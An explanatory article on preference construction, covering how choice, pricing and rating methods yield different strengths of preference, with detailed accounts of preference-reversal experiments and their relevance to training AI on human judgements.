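# Preference construction and how measured strength of preference depends on the method

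## What it means to measure how much someone cares

In preference construction, a person forms a preference while answering a question about it, rather than retrieving one they already held. Psychologists and economists arrived at the idea when they tried to measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another and found that the result depended on the task they used. These tasks, called elicitation methods, include choosing between two things, pricing them and rating them. The same person could appear to have a stronger preference under one method than under another, and sometimes to prefer a different option.

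The problem becomes practical when someone has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Suppose a town uses an AI system to help it place a stop for a new night bus. The stop can go outside Ines's rented flat or Martin's house, and both object. The system first takes a vote, and each objection counts as one. It then asks for the smallest monthly payment each would accept to live with the stop. Ines answers £50 and Martin £500, so his objection weighs ten times as much as hers. Finally, it asks how strongly they object on a scale from 0 to 100. Ines gives 90 and Martin 60, so hers now weighs 1.5 times as much as his. Even if both residents answer every question honestly, the vote is a tie, and the stop would go outside Ines's flat if the system used the payments but outside Martin's house if it used the ratings.

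### Order and intensity

A vote records an ordinal preference, meaning which outcome a person wants or, at most, the order in which they rank several. A cardinal preference also includes how large the gaps between the ranks are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the difference with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. You can't tell from the ranking alone whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

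Ordinal numbers are therefore useless for adding and averaging, which weighing stakes requires. The same entry gives an example with two gambles. One offers an even chance of outcomes with ordinal values 2 and 4, the other an even chance of outcomes valued 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But the 5 only means "best of the four", so it could be replaced with 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better, though nothing about the person has changed.

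*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) turned this into an impossibility proof about training language models. Suppose one model answers a first prompt better and another answers a second prompt better. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their recorded comparisons are identical, so any procedure that uses only those comparisons must select the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help. The argument also applies outside language models, since two towns could return the same votes on a bus stop even if the amounts at stake were quite different.

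For part of the twentieth century, economists tried to do without intensity of preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) tells the history, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should keep to rankings. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to restore intensity without referring to pleasure. Suppose an experimenter offers the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjusts the probability until the traveller finds the two offers equally good. If that probability is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5, it is 4. The zero and the unit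 are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are fixed.

Because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, no lottery question links Ines's scale to Martin's. Two people can give identical answers to every such question even if one finds the options anything from unbearable to wonderful and the other finds them all mildly bad. The town therefore needs to measure the gaps between options for each person, and it needs a further assumption to compare those gaps between people. Different elicitation methods can give different results even for the gaps within one person's preferences.

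### Choosing, pricing and rating

A single choice shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. To infer strength from choices, a researcher can offer lotteries and assume that people value a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. A researcher can also repeat the same choice and assume that people choose less consistently when they value the options almost equally.

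A price can be the most a person would give to get something, called willingness to pay, or the least they would take to give it up, called willingness to accept. Slovic's 1995 review *The Construction of Preference* quotes early experimenters asking people the most they would pay for a chance to play a gamble and the least for which they would sell a ticket to play it. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble.

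Using prices as a cardinal measure of strength of preference, so that £500 shows a preference ten times as strong as £50, assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money. Whitfill and Slocum state this assumption in a footnote. It means that an extra pound adds the same amount of utility however many pounds a person already has. Suppose a quiet street is worth v to someone who has m pounds. Their utility is v + m with the quiet street and m without it. The most they would pay to get it and the least they would take to lose it are then both v, which is the strength of their preference. If an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, this equality fails in the comparison that matters most for the bus stop, because Martin's £500 may express a weaker objection than Ines's £50.

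A rating depends on how people use numbers and involves neither money nor chance. The step from 60 to 70 has to represent the same difference in strength as the step from 80 to 90. If the town wants to compare residents, a 60 has to mean the same thing for each of them. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales for the related reason that a score of 1 out of 5 does not mean one fifth as good as 5 out of 5. Their objection is about ratios, whereas equal steps would be enough for comparing gaps. But people don't necessarily space their answers evenly just because the numbers on a form are evenly spaced.

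Physical measurement also has several methods, and they agree. Slovic, drawing on earlier work with Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath, likens choice to a pan balance, which shows directly which of two objects is heavier. Pricing and rating resemble a sliding scale, which weighs one object at a time. Both instruments rank two stones in the same order. Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent methods of eliciting preferences also give the same order.

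For choices and prices the requirement has an exact form. Write C(A) for the certainty equivalent of a gamble A. Procedure invariance holds if a person prefers A to a sure sum X exactly when C(A) is greater than X, and finds them equally good exactly when C(A) equals X. Now suppose the person prefers A to B. A is as good as the sum C(A), and B is as good as the sum C(B), so a person with transitive preferences must prefer C(A) to C(B). Since people prefer more money to less, it follows that:

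If A ≻ B, then C(A) > C(B).

(The sign ≻ means "preferred to".) This requirement concerns only order, so two methods could meet it and still disagree widely about strength. It also applies to one person at a time. Ines and Martin do not violate it, because different units could explain the whole mismatch between their answers. Ines would violate it if she chose a noise barrier over a parking permit and then put a higher price on the permit. Experimenters have recorded such preference reversals with gambles since 1971, and Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, attributed them mainly to a failure of procedure invariance. If the order changes with the method, no single set of utilities can explain all of a person's answers.

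### A hidden value plus noise

People also vary within a single method. Martin may rate his objection at 60 today and 70 next week, and nobody would conclude from this alone that he has no settled view. The standard measurement model deals with such variation by splitting each answer in two:

answer = latent utility + random error

Latent utility is an unobserved quantity of value that the model assumes to lie behind the answers. When someone chooses between A and B, the model supposes that each option's utility, u(A) or u(B), picks up an error of its own on that occasion, and that the person takes whichever total is larger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual next step. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic curve, and the probability of choosing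 A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) shows that errors from an ordinary bell curve give almost the same probabilities, so the choice of error curve matters little here.

Researchers mostly use the formula to infer utilities from observed choices. Solving it for the difference in utility gives u(A) − u(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has odds of three to one, so the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. An even split gives 0, and a 90% rate gives ln 9, or about 2.2. The model is testable because these differences can be added. If a person chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the difference between A and C should be 2 ln 3 = ln 9, so the person should choose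 A over C 90% of the time.

The unit of the 1.1 is the size of the error, and the scale has no fixed zero because the formula uses only differences in utility. Multiplying all the utilities and all the errors by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory on the closely related logit model, therefore sets the scale to 1, but warns that a quantity may exist even if nobody can identify it. The convention does no harm while the errors stay the same size, but they may differ between people. If two residents have the same underlying gap of 1.1 and the second's errors are half as large, the first chooses A 75% of the time and the second 90%. The formula then gives the second twice the strength of preference, although the only difference is that the second answers more consistently.

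Whitfill and Slocum raise a related objection. Almost everyone will choose a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so the model assigns both improvements roughly the same importance. A choice rate measures how reliably people can tell which option they prefer. It reflects how much they care only when the options are close enough for people to waver.

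Whitfill and Slocum also tested the model against the prices five people said they would pay for the better of two AI answers, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on those prices predicted held-out prices with a squared error about 56% smaller than a model trained only on choices. So the prices contain regular information that the choices lack. It is harder to tell whether that information is about strength of preference, since the predictions were scored against prices. Whitfill and Slocum add that the prices bunch more tightly than a logistic curve would, which they count against the Bradley-Terry model. That seems weaker evidence, because the pooled prices mix real differences between thousands of pairs with whatever error people made on each.

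### Errors that repetition leaves in place

The standard model has a comforting property: random error shrinks with repetition. If Martin's ratings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of a hundred independent ratings has a standard deviation of only 2. The comfort depends on the word "random". Suppose the method itself also pushes the answer:

answer = latent utility + effect of the method + random error

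If a measurement method shifts a person's ratings up or down, the average of many ratings approaches the utility plus that shift. Collecting a thousand ratings instead of a hundred makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. If the method shifts every option by the same amount, the shift cancels out when a researcher subtracts one option's rating from another's. A method that shifts some options more than others distorts these differences, and can reverse the order of the options if the shifts are unequal enough.

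Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of AI models on people's judgements of their answers. They say that disagreement is mostly random error, and that pooling many judgements recovers a true signal, when the judges share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the interface does not systematically distort those views. Many comparisons between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one plausibly meet these conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but measurable preference, but they caution that the same 75% can come from someone with no preference, or from a reaction to wording or order.

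If a judge always picks the answer on the left, and a form shows A on the left in three trials out of four, the judge chooses A 75% of the time. The formula then returns a difference of ln 3, even though the judge has no preference for A. Showing A on each side equally often brings the rate to 50% and the difference to zero. This remedy doesn't carry over to choosing and pricing, because there is no obvious midpoint between them as there is between left and right. Averaging their results would only produce a third method with its own effect.

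How researchers should handle a disagreement between methods depends on what the latent utility is, and they need evidence to decide between three possibilities. The first is that it is a stored value. On this view, Ines objects to the bus stop by some definite amount before anyone asks, and each method measures that amount with its own distortion. Researchers could then hope to estimate and remove the distortions, and the corrected measurements should converge.

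The second possibility is that how much someone cares is a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a representation that gives each option an interval instead of a single number, and counts A as preferred to B only if all of A's interval lies above all of B's. If Ines's objection is worth anything from £40 to £120 a month to her, one method can yield £50 and another £100 without either being wrong, because there is no single true figure. Changing the method may alter comparisons between options whose ranges overlap, but should not alter comparisons between options whose ranges are well separated.

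The third possibility is a value that the person forms only when asked. Slovic opens his review with a story that Tversky and Richard Thaler tell about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them and another calls them as they are, and both assume that each pitch was already a ball or a strike. The third says that the pitches are nothing until he calls them. On that view, Ines has reasons, memories and a dislike of noise before the question comes, but no amount, and a different question would lead her to form a different amount from those same reasons, memories and dislike.

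## Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic set out to produce preference reversals before anyone had reported one. The two psychologists had noticed in 1968 that people's choices between gambles mostly followed the chances of winning, while the prices they put on gambles mostly followed the size of the prize. So a suitable pair of gambles ought to lead the same person to choose one and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this prediction with pairs such as the following:

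- The P-bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $-bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The P-bet almost always wins a small amount, while the $-bet usually loses but sometimes wins four times as much. Their expected values (average payoffs over many plays) are $3.95 and $3.94, so someone who cares only about the average has almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

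### One choice and two prices

In the first experiment, which involved no real money, 173 male students chose one bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket.

On average, the students priced P-bets 7 cents below expected value and $-bets $3.56 above it. A student whose prices differed from expected value by those amounts would ask $3.88 for the P-bet above and $7.50 for the $-bet. If he had earlier chosen to play the P-bet, he would have reversed his preference. His prices mean that he finds the P-bet as good as $3.88 and the $-bet as good as $7.50, so his choice implies that he would rather have $3.88 than $7.50.

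Researchers call this pattern, choosing the P-bet and pricing the $-bet higher, a standard reversal. A person can also do the opposite, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted only standard reversals, and these were much the more common in all three of their experiments:

| Participants | Task | P-bet choices reversed | $-bet choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
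| 173 students | Selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| 74 students | Buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

The imbalance was smallest with buying prices. People offer less to buy a bet than they demand to sell it, and the students' average price for $-bets fell to just below expected value. Under expected-utility theory, some reversals can occur with buying prices, because paying for a bet lowers all its outcomes, but none should occur with selling prices, where they were more frequent.

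In the real-money experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic worked with each student individually and played the bets on a roulette wheel. Each student went through the choices and prices three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before he gave his final, binding ones. The selling procedure gave him a reason to name his true price. After he named a price, the experimenter drew a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, he played it. Suppose a bet is worth $5 to him. If he asks $7 and the offer is $6, he misses a sale he wanted. If he asks $4 and the offer is $4.50, he has to sell for too little. Asking $5 avoids both mistakes.

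Afterwards the experimenters tried to talk eleven of the students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The other five heard how a trader could exploit them. At the prices above, the trader sells the student the $-bet for $7.50, swaps it for the P-bet, which the student says he would rather play, and buys the P-bet back for $3.88. The student is $3.62 poorer and owns nothing, and the trader can start again. Three of the five then changed an answer, but two refused and insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

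### Could random error produce the imbalance?

People make slips, and slips alone would produce some reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote down a model of this. Suppose a person truly favours the P-bet with probability p, in choosing and pricing alike. Let r be the probability that the choice comes out the wrong way round, and s the probability that the order of the prices does. A reversal then requires exactly one slip:

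standard reversals = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

opposite reversals = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

If choosing and pricing have the same error rate (r = s), both expressions reduce to r(1 − r) for any value of p, so the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, standard reversals made up 42.5% of all choices and opposite reversals 3.1%.

Unequal error rates can produce an imbalance. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives (2p − 1)(s − r), which is positive if people mostly favour the P-bet and make more errors in pricing than in choosing, or mostly favour the $-bet and make more errors in choosing. But if people are right more often than wrong in each task, the bet they choose more often must also be the one they price higher more often. In the three experiments, students chose the P-bet 51%, 53% and 57% of the time but priced it higher only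 12%, 39% and 30% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic found no value of p that fitted these results and rejected random error as the sole cause.

The model comes close to fitting the first experiment only if the students' choices were practically coin tosses, but the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average rating was 3.10 when they chose a P-bet and later priced the $-bet higher, and 3.06 when their prices agreed with the choice. So the strength of preference that students reported did not predict whether their prices would agree with their choices.

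### The casino

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes a repeat of the experiment in the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, which they published as a journal article the following year. A professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks, using a computer display and a roulette wheel. Players bought chips with their own money, chose between bets and later priced each bet under a random-offer procedure like the earlier one. Forty-four people completed 53 games. Seven worked as dealers in the city, and the others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

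On bets with a positive expected value, players who had chosen the P-bet priced the $-bet higher 81% of the time. Players who had chosen the $-bet priced the P-bet higher 10% of the time. These rates are almost the same as those of the students playing for imaginary money.

The casino game also included bad bets, made by swapping the wins and losses, which test whether people overprice attractive bets because they like playing or feel that a high asking price must be to their advantage. The price of a bad bet is what the player would pay the dealer to avoid playing it. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that players would choose the $-bet, with its large possible loss, and then pay more to avoid it than to avoid the P-bet. A liking for play would work against this reversal, because someone who likes to play would pay little to avoid a bet. The predicted reversal followed 76% of choices of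 the bad $-bet, while the opposite reversal followed 20% of choices of the bad P-bet. These figures leave out about a third of the pairs of bad bets, mostly because players had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other, so the evidence is less complete than for good bets.

Players bet real money, but the stakes were low. They could set the value of each chip anywhere from 5 cents to $5, and nobody chose more than 25 cents. Even so, over a whole game, one player won $83.50 and another lost $82.75.

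### An attempt to make the effect go away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott took up the subject in 1979. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a review of the research, quotes their aim of running experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They suspected that features of the earlier experiments had produced the reversals, and they changed these features:

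- Poor motivation. Most earlier participants played for imaginary money, and the 14 students in the real-money experiment played for points without knowing the exchange rate. Grether and Plott paid one group a flat $7 and let another play for dollars. Reversals were frequent in both groups.
- Changing wealth. A person who plays many bets for real grows richer or poorer along the way and may become more or less willing to take risks. Grether and Plott drew a single decision at random at the end and paid out only on that one, and the reversals remained.
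- Indifference. Someone who has to pick between two equally good bets may pick either. Participants could say that they were indifferent, and reversals were still common among those who stated a preference.
- A habit of haggling. The words "selling price" may prompt people to ask for more than their true minimum. In a second experiment some participants instead named the exact amount that they would find as good as the bet. They reversed about as often.

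Participants who were paid a flat fee reversed 56% of their P-bet choices, and those playing for money reversed 70%. Grether and Plott concluded, to their surprise, that real stakes made the effect stronger.

Braga shows that this last conclusion depends on the denominator. The percentages here exclude ties. Participants playing for money chose the P-bet less often than those who weren't (36% against 49%), so their standard reversals were slightly rarer as a share of all choices (26% against 29%). Paid participants chose the P-bet in 32% of the cases where they had priced the $-bet higher, and the $-bet in 46% of the cases where they had priced the P-bet higher, so the usual imbalance disappears when reversals are counted this way.

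The paid group presents a more serious difficulty, because the 1971 error model fits its answers exactly if people truly favour the $-bet 88% of the time, put their two prices in the wrong order 8% of the time and make the wrong choice 32% of the time. This is weak evidence for the model, since three adjustable numbers can fit many different sets of results, and it seems odd that people would get a straight choice wrong four times as often as a pair of prices. But the fit does mean that an imbalance in one round of answers can't rule out random error. Braga also considers it an open question how far the pattern exceeds what chance could produce. Answering it requires repeated choices and repeated prices from the same people.

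Other economists tried stronger incentives. Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel multiplied the amounts in the bets by a hundred, in play money, and let 84 people compete for shares of 2,000 real Swiss francs. Participants reversed 45% of their P-bet choices, compared with 67% for the same bets in Grether and Plott's experiment. Robert Reilly put the participants' initial $4 on the desk in front of them, so that losses would feel real, and told some of them the expected value of each bet. Reversals became less frequent in both studies but did not disappear.

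Glenn Harrison argued in 1994 that people still had almost nothing to lose, because an inaccurate selling price costs money only if the random offer falls between the stated price and the true one. He estimated that inconsistency in Reilly's experiment cost 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if that decision was the one played for real. Braga replies that nobody can observe the true price and that Harrison probably calculated a minimum. If the $-bet's stated price is above the P-bet's price and its true value is below it by the same amount, the expected cost is four times Harrison's figure.

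Harrison also changed the bets so that the P-bet had the higher expected value. Reversals of both kinds fell from 45% of choices to 15% when the gap was 50 cents, and to 10% when it was a dollar. A dollar was between 26% and 79% of what the $-bets were worth, so the drop is not surprising. It is equally consistent with each person having a range of acceptable values and with each person having a fixed value that pricing distorts by a limited amount.

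Tighter experimental control has not reconciled preference reversals with the standard theory either. *Testing explanations of preference reversal* (Cubitt, Munro and Starmer, 2004) reports a pattern of reversals that contradicts all the best-known explanations economists had proposed.

### Adding a fixed sum to the comparison

A reversal shows that a person's choice conflicts with their prices, but not why. The person may have overpriced the $-bet or underpriced the P-bet. Or the prices may be accurate and the preferences intransitive, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tversky and colleagues separated these possibilities in 1990 by also having participants compare each bet with a sum of money fixed in advance.

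Take the student who chose the P-bet and set prices of $3.88 and $7.50, and suppose that the fixed sum is $5. By his prices, he should prefer the $-bet to $5 and $5 to the P-bet. His actual choices give one of four diagnoses:

| $-bet or $5? | P-bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $5 | Intransitive choices |
| $5 | $5 | Overpriced $-bet |
| $-bet | P-bet | Underpriced P-bet |
| $5 | P-bet | Both bets mispriced |

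In the first row, his choices agree with his prices, yet he prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $5, and $5 to the P-bet. In the second row, he chooses $5 over the $-bet after pricing the bet at $7.50, so his price was too high judged by his own choices.

Tversky and colleagues attributed nearly two thirds of the reversals they diagnosed to people overpricing the $-bet alone, and no more than 10% to intransitivity. In the remaining quarter or so, people underpriced the P-bet, with or without overpricing the $-bet. On this evidence, people's choices were mostly consistent with one another, and most reversals came from mispricing the bets.

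Those shares are less certain than the reversals themselves because of how participants were paid. Tversky and colleagues drew a pair of bets, and the participant played either the one they had chosen or the one they had priced higher. This avoids the random-offer sale, which is certain to reward honest prices only if people's preferences over lotteries satisfy a further assumption called independence. But it rewards only the order of the prices. A participant who added a dollar to both prices would have played the same bets and won the same money. Participants had a financial reason to put the two bets in the right order, so failures to do so are informative. But the diagnosis depends on whether each price is above or below the fixed sum, and participants had no financial reason to get the level of either price right.

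### Money now or money later

Reversals also occur with delayed payments that involve no gamble. Tversky and colleagues asked people about hypothetical sums payable at various dates, from $1,525 in six months to $3,550 in ten years. People often chose the smaller, sooner payment but said they would want more immediate cash in exchange for the larger, later one. The causes were similar to those for gambles. Overpricing of the later payment alone accounted for 55% of the diagnosed reversals, and intransitivity accounted for 15%.

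Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, returned to one of these pairs and repeated every question to separate wavering from systematic disagreement. They asked 122 people online to compare £1,600 in eighteen months with £2,500 in five years, again hypothetically. Each person chose between the two payments four times. They also used a slider, four times for each payment, to show how much cash today would be equally good. Finally, they chose between each payment and each of eleven amounts of immediate cash, from £400 to £1,400, four times per comparison.

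Those cash choices give a second valuation without requiring anyone to state a price. Li and Loomes estimated the amount at which a person would take the cash half the time. Every four choices of cash lower the estimate by one £100 step, or £25 per choice, so someone who takes the cash in 12 of the 44 comparisons has a value of £1,450 − (£25 × 12) = £1,150.

Only about a sixth of the participants made cash choices consistent with a fixed value for a given payment, and more than half switched sides at three or more of the eleven amounts. The analysis of reversals covered 102 people, of whom 70 chose the sooner payment at least three times out of four. On the slider, though, the average value was £1,500 for the later payment and £1,245 for the sooner one. Forty-seven people made the standard reversal, choosing the sooner payment most of the time but valuing the later one more highly, and one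 person did the opposite. Because Li and Loomes used each person's median slider answer and majority choice, occasional slips are unlikely to explain this imbalance.

The reversals largely persisted when Li and Loomes replaced the slider values with values inferred from cash choices. The count was 38 to 2, or 29 to 1 when they ignored differences of £25 or less. Mispricing can't explain these cases, because nobody stated a price. A person in this group tends to choose the later payment over, say, £900 in cash, £900 over the sooner payment, and the sooner payment over the later one, so the choices alone form a cycle.

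Li and Loomes attribute their disagreement with Tversky and colleagues to a flaw in the 1990 diagnosis, which used only those reversals where the fixed sum fell between the two stated prices. This discarded just under half of the reversals with gambles and almost two thirds of those with dated payments. It also meant the diagnosis could not detect when someone had overpriced both options. Consider a person whose choices imply £925 for the later payment and £875 for the sooner one, but who states £1,250 and £1,150. The fixed sum must lie between the stated prices, so suppose it is £1,200. The person takes £1,200 over either payment, and the 1990 method records only that the later payment was overpriced. If the experimenters had offered £900 instead, the same person would have chosen in a circle.

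Most people overpriced both payments. Of the 102 participants, 84 gave the sooner payment a higher value on the slider than their choices implied, and 94 did so for the later payment. A 2017 study of gambles by Loomes and Ganna Pogrebna also found both bets overpriced, the $-bet by far more. Li and Loomes used one pair of payments and no real money, so their results don't settle how much intransitivity there is in general, or how much there was in the gambling experiments. But they do weaken the case for treating choices as the sound measure and correcting prices to match, because if choices alone can form a circle, no single set of utilities fits even the choices.

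Calling a payment "overpriced" also assumes that choices are right. Li and Loomes question this by calculating the annual return at which each immediate value would grow into the promised payment. The values inferred from choices imply that people demand about 49% a year to wait for the sooner payment and 23% for the later one. The slider values imply 18% and 11%, closer to the returns found in much of the economy. By that standard, the slider values are more reasonable, and people's choices undervalue both payments.

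## Why choices and prices disagree

If researchers knew why choices and prices differ, they would know which to trust, or how to correct them. People may weigh money and chance differently when choosing between bets than when pricing them. They may be unsure what a bet is worth, and have more room to overprice some bets than others. Or they may find some bets harder than others to compare with money. Any of these could produce the standard preference reversals, so more examples of those reversals do not help decide between the explanations. The useful experiments change the units in which people answer, or replace stated prices with repeated choices.

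### More weight on money when the answer is in money

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988 that the weight a person gives to each attribute of an option depends on the task, through two effects. Under scale compatibility, an attribute counts for more when it is measured in the same units as the answer, so the size of the prize counts for more when people set a price than when they choose. Under prominence, the attribute a person considers most important counts for more in a choice than in other tasks. For most people facing a gamble, that attribute is the chance of winning, although researchers dispute whether prominence applies to gambles.

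Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, express the proposal in one formula. For a gamble that pays an amount a with probability p:

U(p, a) = log p + α log a

Here α is the weight on money relative to the weight on chance. When α is 1, the weights are equal, and when it is below 1, chance counts for more. The same person can have one α when choosing and another when setting a price.

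Kim and colleagues had 24 people make 100 choices and price 100 single gambles, then played one decision for real money. The average α, the weight on the amount, was 0.77 in choices and 1.03 in prices. Without logarithms, the formula ranks gambles by p × a^α, where p is the chance of winning and a is the amount. An 84% chance of $20 (the P-bet) and a 24% chance of $70 (the $-bet) are each worth $16.80 on average. The P-bet scores higher with the weight from choices, 8.4 to 6.3, but the $-bet scores higher with the weight from prices, 19.1 to 18.4.

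The formula predicts the direction of the reversal but not its size. Kim and colleagues treated the pricing scores as dollar prices, so the average weights imply a gap of about 70 cents for this pair. But when participants had chosen the P-bet both times they saw a pair, they priced the $-bet $10.37 higher on average. A single α also cannot separate the two effects, because either one would make α lower in choices than in prices.

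Eye tracking recorded which numbers participants looked at. While choosing, they looked at a gamble's chance of winning 4.3 times on average and at its prize 3.9 times. While pricing, they looked at the chance 6.1 times and the prize 6.7 times. For 37% of the pairs with matched expected values, they chose the P-bet twice but priced the $-bet higher. They did the opposite for less than 1%.

These shifts in gaze are in the direction the theory requires, but they are small, and Kim and colleagues did not control where people looked. Participants may have looked at the prizes because they were already giving them more weight. Gaze also did not correspond closely to weight. In pricing, participants weighed money and chance almost equally but still looked more at the money. Differences in gaze between people did not significantly predict how often they reversed their preferences, though a sample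 of 24 could easily be too small to detect such a relationship.

An older experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that people give more weight to the numbers they look at. According to Kim and colleagues, Johnson, Payne and Bettman (1988) wrote some probabilities as awkward fractions such as 399/456, and people then spent a larger share of their time on the probabilities and reversed their preferences more often. If that extra attention had given the probabilities more weight during pricing, reversals should have become rarer. People may have looked longer because the fractions were hard to use.

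### Room to go too high

MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that reversals could arise without any change in weights. A person may have only a rough idea of what a bet is worth. A 30% chance of £40 (the $-bet) must be worth less than £40, and a 70% chance of £15 (the P-bet) less than £15, but no price between zero and those limits is obviously wrong. An unsure person can therefore price the $-bet up to £28 above its expected value of £12, but the P-bet only up to £4.50 above its expected value of £10.50. Both bets can be underpriced by similar amounts. Unsure people will therefore tend to overprice the $-bet, even if they lean towards the P-bet when they choose.

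The same reasoning predicts the opposite of the usual reversal when people state what chance of winning £60 would be exactly as good as each bet. Their answer for the P-bet could be anything up to 70%, since a 70% chance of £60 is plainly better than a 70% chance of £15, but the limit for the $-bet is 30%. Because answers have more room to go up for the P-bet, some people should choose the $-bet yet state a higher equivalent chance for the P-bet.

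Butler and Loomes tested these ideas in an experiment published in 2007. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) reports that the experiment found "some evidence" that people's uncertainty varied as MacCrimmon and Smith had conjectured. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) cites it as showing that the usual reversals disappear in aggregate when the units change. Both descriptions could be right. A format that raises the value people give the P-bet makes valuations more consistent with choices among people who choose the P-bet, and less consistent among people who choose the $-bet. If most people choose the P-bet, the averages can agree even as opposite reversals become more common.

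Scale compatibility also predicts that the pattern will depend on the units people answer in. If they answer in probabilities, the chance of winning should count for more, so they should value the P-bet more highly. A change in the pattern with probability answers is therefore evidence against a fixed preference for high prizes, but it doesn't show whether the cause is imprecision or changing weights.

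### Prices inferred from repeated choices

If reversals happen simply because people waver, asking each question several times and using the typical answer should remove most of them. Loomes and Pogrebna tried this with 184 people at the University of Warwick. The $-bet gave a 25% chance of £50 and the P-bet an 80% chance of £12. Each person chose eight times between the two bets, and four times between each bet and every sure sum from £4 to £11, with other questions in between. Loomes and Pogrebna used the choices involving sure sums to infer a value for each bet, as Li and Loomes later did for dated payments.

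The same people also valued each bet four times on a slider. Loomes and Pogrebna avoided mentioning prices, buying or selling, and used the random-offer procedure to reward accurate answers. They took each person's median answer.

| | Inferred from choices | Stated on the slider |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the $-bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of the P-bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People making the standard reversal | 12 | 117 |
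| People making the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

Reversals largely disappeared when Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values of both bets from choices, but returned when the same people stated values directly. An earlier experiment with 101 people and a different pair of bets also produced few reversals when values were inferred from choices. Nine were in the standard direction and one was in the opposite direction, and the largest discrepancy was £1.50. Most people's choices between gambles and money were therefore consistent with one order of preference. In Li and Loomes's experiment, however, reversals persisted even with values inferred from choices.

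Wavering can explain some of the few circular choices that remained. In an example that Loomes and Pogrebna work through, people find the $-bet, the P-bet and some sure sum equally good, but waver more about the $-bet. If the sum is then raised somewhat, each person has a 27% chance of preferring the $-bet to it and a 7% chance of preferring the P-bet to it. The chance that someone chooses the $-bet over the sum, the sum over the P-bet, and the P-bet over the $-bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 2.6%. An experimenter would therefore see the first cycle nearly five times as often as the second, even though nobody's underlying preferences are circular.

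Wavering can't explain the slider results. Of the 117 people who made the standard reversal, 102 had chosen the P-bet all eight times. Eighty-five of them had also valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay.

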